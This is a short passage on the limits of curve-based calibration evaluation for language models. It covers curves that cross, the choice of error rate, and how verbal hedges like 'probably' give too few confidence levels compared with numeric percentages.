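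A curve is harder to use than a single number in a leaderboard or as a training reward, because two models' curves can cross. Someone then has to decide which error rate matters for the intended use. The method also needs a confidence level for each answer, and a model that uses only "probably" and "possibly" provides too few levels for a detailed curve. Testers could ask for percentages instead, but they would be evaluating those percentages rather than the hedges that readers normally see.
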